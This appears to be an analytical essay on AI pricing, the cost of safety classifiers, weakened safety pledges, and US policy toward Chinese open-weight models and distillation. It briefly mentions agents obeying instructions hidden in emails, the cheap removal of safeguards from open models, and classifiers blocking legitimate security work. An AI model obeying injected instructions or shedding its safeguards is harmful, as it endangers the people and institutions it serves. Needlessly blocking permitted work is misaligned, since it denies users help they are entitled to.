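*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper next version. An inexpensive first check runs on every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. For example, if a full check costs 24% as much as generating the answer and only one conversation in 50 needs it, full checks add about half a percent to the average cost. Anthropic puts the whole system's overhead at about 1%, and the system refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

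This explains little of the price gap, as the table shows. The table treats the whole price of Claude Fable 5 as the cost of running the model and its classifiers, which is a large overestimate.

| Model | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 |
| Fable 5 without classifiers that add 1% | $49.50 |
| Fable 5 without classifiers that add 23.7% | $40.42 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 |
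| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.87 |

Even without the expensive 2025 classifiers, Fable would cost 2.7 times as much as K3 and 46 times as much as V4-Pro.

Classifiers are only part of the cost of safety. Anthropic also pays people to test models, investigate misuse and study alignment, and some of this work needs a lot of computing. Computing took 48 cents of each dollar of revenue in the second quarter. If a tenth of that computing went to safety, Anthropic could stop the work and lower its prices by about 5% while keeping the same profit. If it gave up its profit as well, it could lower them by another 8%. The two price cuts together would still be far smaller than the price gap between Claude and the cheap open models.

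The rest of the gap must come mostly from model size, research costs and the overhead of a large company. Doubling the arithmetic a model does for each token roughly doubles the cost of running it, a far bigger increase than an efficient classifier adds. Followers also don't have to pay for research that the leaders have already done. So a safety-focused developer that dropped its safeguards would still be much more expensive than DeepSeek.

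### Whether buyers pay for safety

Safeguards may cost developers more in lost sales than in computing. Claude's classifiers sometimes interrupt legitimate security work, and in earlier cases customers turned to GLM-5.2 or a fallback model when American safeguards interfered with their work.

In a much more public case, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warns in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm", and of customers who may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

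The dispute doesn't seem to have hurt overall sales much. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. CNBC reported that Claude rose to the top of Apple's list of free apps just after the dispute, so some consumers may have liked the company better for refusing, or heard of it for the first time. Anthropic's models were also improving quickly, which makes it hard to tell how much the refusal helped or hurt sales.

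Buyers pay for some kinds of safety. A bank has reason to prefer an agent that resists hijacking and keeps customer data private, but it gains almost nothing when Claude refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon. Developers have to pay for much of the protection against that kind of misuse out of their profits.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

US export restrictions, not competition, caused the three-week suspension of Claude Fable 5 that began in June 2026, and there is little evidence that its users moved to open models in large numbers. Open models received less than 4% of spending on Vercel's gateway in June, even though Fable was unavailable for more than half the month, so most of the money seems to have gone to other closed models. Open models did reach 29% of the gateway's tokens that month. Some of that work may have come from Fable, since a customer who replaced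 it with DeepSeek would use many tokens but spend very little.

The suspension may have done more lasting damage to customers' trust. Businesses that had built products on Fable learned that the government could cut off their access without warning, whereas nobody can withdraw a model they have already downloaded. According to Zhou, Anthropic says in its prospectus that similar restrictions could return, last longer or cover more of its models.

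### Which rivals led to weaker commitments

In April 2025, OpenAI stated in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous abilities, that it might adjust its requirements in response to a less careful rival. It also promised to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. This limits how far its standards could fall, but if the rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still keep the promise.

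OpenAI published this clause three months after R1, but it depends on what a rival's model can do and doesn't mention price. R1 was impressive at mathematics, and nobody had shown that it was unusually dangerous. OpenAI probably had in mind companies such as Google, Meta and xAI, or a future Chinese developer at the frontier. By August 2026 the clause could plausibly have applied to a cheap model, because in Anthropic's tests Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos model at writing working attacks.

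Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The old policy committed it to pause if it couldn't make a dangerous model safe enough. The new one separates what Anthropic will do whatever other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic said that measuring dangerous abilities had proved harder than it expected, that governments had done little, and that one company couldn't meet the strictest requirements alone.

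Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to commit to stopping alone if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Time, Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders thought it was ahead in the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Kaplan's description fits OpenAI and Google much better than a company selling cheaper models that are a year behind. But a cheap follower can also affect whether Anthropic delays, since Anthropic is less clearly ahead if a Chinese model is three months behind than if it is a year behind.

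Lost revenue can't explain why Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, because its quarterly revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. Google and Meta had also weakened their pledges, although both have other businesses that earn very large profits. A company with plenty of money may still decide that a promise puts it at too great a disadvantage when its rivals haven't made the same one.

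In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in frontier AI. Elon Musk and the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). None of them offered to slow down alone. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but the rest of its plan has to apply to the whole industry. Companies worried mainly about cheap imitators would have little reason to ask for rules that bind each other, so the rivals that concerned them were again other frontier developers.

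Anthropic's governance gives it some protection from shareholders who might want to cut safety work. According to its *S-1*, the law requires Anthropic to balance profit against its public purpose, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on other matters. These arrangements wouldn't help if the founders decided they had to move faster to keep up.

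Cheap models give Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to keep developing new abilities. When the price of a given ability falls about 13-fold a year, a developer needs new ones to have something expensive to sell. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to speed up AI development, and that the company claims it will lose to rivals if this fails.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. By one estimate, Kimi K3 was about five months behind the leading models at release. A 60-to-90-day wait could use up roughly half of an American developer's lead if Chinese developers didn't also wait.

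## The US dispute over restricting Chinese open models

American businesses can still legally use Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models. The US government spent much of 2026 considering whether to make that harder, partly to punish companies that copy American models and partly because officials feared dependence on China. By early December it had removed DeepSeek from civilian agencies' computers and threatened to do much more. Such measures could protect Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue, but most would do little to stop people from misusing models they have already downloaded.

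### From the April memorandum to the November report

On April 23, 2026, White House adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, that accused companies based mainly in China of using proxy accounts to copy American models on an industrial scale. The memorandum also committed the government to sharing intelligence with American developers and exploring ways to hold copiers accountable, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

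The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require the government to assess copying attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorize sanctions against them. The Senate also has a sanctions proposal.

Moonshot became the main target in July, after Kratsios accused it of copying Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Moonshot denied this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP", as TechRadar reported. Officials also discussed limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings, which could discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The year before, the Commerce Department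 had considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign companies.

The Department of Homeland Security went further on October 19, when it banned DeepSeek's technology from all federal civilian agencies' systems. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the order in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) and promoted his No Adversarial AI Act, which would extend the ban to every AI model from a foreign adversary.

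On November 20, 2026, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They compared the models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecom company. American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress warned about it in 2012 because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want companies to keep an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product.

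The Huawei comparison fits some companies better than others. A business that rents Kimi through a marketplace can replace it by changing a line of code, while one that has trained an open model on its own data would have to repeat that training. The chairmen estimate that replacing such adapted models would take months, and say that finding them all is harder than finding equipment. Cursor's Composer 2 is partly built on Kimi, for example, but its name doesn't reveal this.

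The White House has been more cautious. Two days before the chairmen's report, Reuters reported that officials were considering making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Disclosure appealed to officials because new restrictions could anger industry or Beijing, according to the story, which the Jerusalem Post carried as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. President Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that same week.

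| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| White House memorandum on distillation | In effect, but without penalties |
| Ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies | In effect |
| Sanctions or an Entity List entry for Moonshot | Threatened in July; no action reported by mid-November |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Bill approved by a House committee in April |
| Senate sanctions proposal | Proposed |
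| No Adversarial AI Act | Bill, not passed when Moolenaar promoted it in October |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act, to promote American open models | Bill that advanced in Congress on September 1 |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion |
| House chairmen's recommendations | Advice only |

Any of these bills that hasn't become law by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it. Congress has been slow to act on AI in general. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In April 2025, the committee on China had already suggested barring federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models (Gizmodo, *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*).

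One restriction has already ended: the export controls that suspended Claude Fable 5 in June.

### Copying as a subsidy

Anthropic and American security officials argue that copying lets competitors with weaker safeguards benefit from American research they didn't pay for. If a developer spends $1 billion learning how to build a good coding agent and another $100 million making it safe, it has to recover $1.1 billion from its customers. A company that copies the agent's outputs can avoid much of the first cost and all of the second, then sell a similar product for less. A better original model gives the copier more useful outputs.

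Kratsios similarly warned in the April memorandum that copiers could sell products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks for a fraction of the cost, and could deliberately remove security protections, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

This is a good argument against copying, and it explains why a company that pays to block copiers might reasonably want government help. But the size of the subsidy is uncertain, and this isn't an argument against open weights as such, because a company that trains an open model without copying anyone gets no subsidy. A company that copies Claude but keeps its own model closed gets the same subsidy as Moonshot would.

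Amodei makes roughly this distinction himself, supporting action against distillation without calling for a ban on open-weight models.

### The July letter and the charge of protectionism

On July 24, two days after Kratsios accused Moonshot, technology companies published an open letter organized by Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They pointed out that open-source software now supports most of the internet and is used by the US military, and argued that open AI models could play a similar role. The signers accept that unlawful copying is a legitimate concern. They want targeted legal and commercial remedies for it, because distillation is also an ordinary technique that many developers need.

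By early August, 235 companies had signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Google signed too. Foundation Capital, an investment firm, noted in *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* that Anthropic was the only major AI company that hadn't.

Many of the signers would profit from open models. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers. OpenAI also signed, even though cheap open models compete with its main product. This suggests that not all closed developers want the government to remove their cheaper rivals, although the evidence is weak because signing a letter takes little effort.

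Nathan Lambert and others worry that restrictions would harm American users, academics and small developers. This is a serious objection because most of the strongest open models are Chinese. Without them, a startup like Lindy might again pay more for AI than for its staff. Restrictions could also hold back safety research that depends on access to a model's weights.

Critics also accuse companies and officials of using safety arguments to protect the leading developers from price competition. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalizing open weights would favor closed systems, which it says are not inherently more secure.

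Menlo Ventures' survey gives a rough idea of how much revenue a ban on Chinese open models might protect. Of every $100 that the surveyed companies spent on models in 2026, about $3.60 went to Chinese open models and $96 to closed ones. If a ban moved that $3.60 to closed models, closed developers' sales to these companies would rise by about 4%. If the companies kept buying the same number of tokens at six times the price, roughly the price ratio on Vercel's gateway, sales would rise by about 22%. The 22% figure is too high, because companies that chose a model for its price would buy fewer tokens or look for an American open model. The survey also leaves out some of the work that companies run on their own machines. But even a few percent is a lot of money for Anthropic, and the benefit would be larger if more customers were about to switch to Chinese models.

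That means a measure deserves more suspicion when it would raise closed developers' sales without making dangerous models harder to get, even though the safety concerns may be sincere.

### What the government can do about downloaded weights

The United States has tried to keep its lead in technology by controlling access to important goods, such as advanced chips. Just Security published an essay in August questioning whether this approach still suits AI. A model's weights are a file, so customs officers can't stop them the way they can stop a shipment of chips. The government could order American websites and hosting companies to remove Kimi K3, which would inconvenience casual users, but people could still get it from foreign sites or from somebody who had already downloaded it.

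Attackers would be the hardest to stop. The House chairmen report that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model costs only a few thousand dollars in computing. They also describe attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American ban on business use would not have affected that attacker.

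Bans on government use are much easier to enforce, because agencies control their own computers and can write conditions into contracts. They plausibly improve security too. An agent that follows instructions hidden in an email could do a lot of damage inside a federal agency, and DeepSeek's older models were very bad at resisting such attacks. The 2025 House investigation also found that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China. That is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's own service, but a downloaded model running on an isolated American server doesn't send data anywhere.

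A ban based on nationality is a crude way to get this benefit. In government tests, GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack, and some American models may do worse. Agencies could instead require all models to pass the same tests and run behind suitable filters. This wouldn't resolve one of the chairmen's main concerns, that models may have hidden flaws that ordinary tests miss. That concern may justify a ban for the most sensitive systems.

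Extending the ban to contractors would affect the market beyond government work. A contractor could use an American model for government work and a Chinese one for everything else, but it would have to keep the two separate and prove that it had. Many would probably find it simpler to use a permitted model for everything. Large companies could absorb the extra cost more easily than small ones.

Placing a company on the Entity List mainly limits what Americans may export to it. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* describes a listing as effectively blocking American access to a developer's technology, but Zhipu is already on the list, and Coinbase still made Zhipu's GLM-5.2 a default model for its engineers. Listing Moonshot could make it harder for the company to buy chips and train its next model, but it wouldn't remove copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

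Financial sanctions could hurt a developer more by cutting it off from American customers and investors. They could also discourage copying if the expected penalty were larger than the saving. It is less clear whether they would stop Americans from using free weights they already have. Chinese developers have made themselves more vulnerable to sanctions by tightening their licenses. The chairmen note that some large commercial users now have to negotiate separate agreements, which an American company might be unable to sign with a sanctioned developer.

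Sanctions for copying also need good evidence. The public evidence that Moonshot copied Claude is fairly strong, but the evidence that K3 learned much from Fable is weak. The proposed public list of copiers would be more convincing if the government published some of its evidence. Otherwise, officials could list a company for undercutting competitors rather than for copying, and outsiders would have trouble telling which was the real reason.

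Disclosure would be cheap and wouldn't force any company to switch models. But customers would learn little about how safely a company uses a Chinese model from a notice that it uses one. Airbnb, for instance, told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through American providers. Customers would learn more if the notice also described the company's filters and what its agents can do without approval. If the purpose is simply to embarrass companies into buying American models, disclosure will protect American developers' revenue more than safety.

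### Letting American companies copy too

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, proposes barring developers from using their terms of service to forbid distillation, which is nearly the opposite of a crackdown.

The current terms restrain American companies much more than Chinese ones. An American startup that broke them by training its model on Claude's answers would risk a lawsuit and the loss of its account. Moonshot and Alibaba are much harder to sue, and Anthropic says they have trained on Claude's answers despite the terms. Thompson's rule would let American developers of open models do the same, which could help them compete with Kimi and Qwen.

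The rule wouldn't necessarily make Chinese copying legal. The government could still punish companies for using stolen cards or false identities, and Anthropic could still refuse to sell to customers in China. The rule by itself also wouldn't force Anthropic to reveal Claude's full reasoning traces.

But the change would make the subsidy larger. If every American competitor could train on Claude's answers, Anthropic would find it harder to recover the cost of its research and might limit access or raise prices, which would hurt honest customers. The copies could also lack Claude's safeguards, as Chinese ones do. A possible compromise would allow distillation only for developers that test their models and publish the results, though someone would have to check the tests.

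Thompson's proposal is the clearest example in this dispute of a measure that would not protect the incumbents' revenue. It would make AI cheaper and weaken China's advantage in open models, but it would probably increase the number of capable models without good safeguards.

### American open models

Supporters and opponents of restrictions agree most on building better American open models. Bessent told Congress in September that such models were the key to competing with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). The House chairmen want the government to give their developers access to federal computing resources. They also want the government to use the models itself, which they think would reassure private buyers.

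The United States already has several open models. OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, and The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* lists Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Muse Glimmer, and Inkling from the startup Thinking Machines. The chairmen nevertheless found that the country lacks a competitive open model at the price and performance that buyers want.

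Money is part of the problem, since a developer can't easily charge for a model that anyone can download. Nvidia can give Nemotron away because more use of AI means more demand for its chips. A startup like Thinking Machines has no chip business to fund its next training run, so federal computing could help it considerably. Legal risk may also discourage developers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbor, which would protect American companies from certain legal claims if they release model weights.

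*Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presents the Open-Source AI Leadership Act as a sign of Washington's anxiety. This is partly true, because buyers moved to Chinese models for their price and quality. Publicizing the risks of Chinese models won't help much unless the American alternatives are about as good.

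Better American models would improve safety only if their developers took more care. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that safer open models should be a national priority. The government could give computing time only to developers that test what their models can do with refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and that withhold the weights if the result is too dangerous. Businesses could then build on a cheap model that had been tested this way, although attackers could still remove its safeguards.

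Subsidies for cheap, reliable American open models look safer than subsidies for an open model at the frontier. An American model about as capable as Kimi K3 could win many of K3's customers and add little to the danger, because attackers already have K3. But a subsidized American model that was better at hacking than any existing open model would help attackers too.

Neither kind would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from price competition. Hosting companies would compete to sell Nemotron or Inkling cheaply, as they did with R1. Some customers who now pay for Claude because they distrust Chinese developers would lose that reason to stay. If the government barred Chinese models and paid for good American replacements, the leading developers could face cheap rivals that banks, contractors and federal agencies were willing to use.
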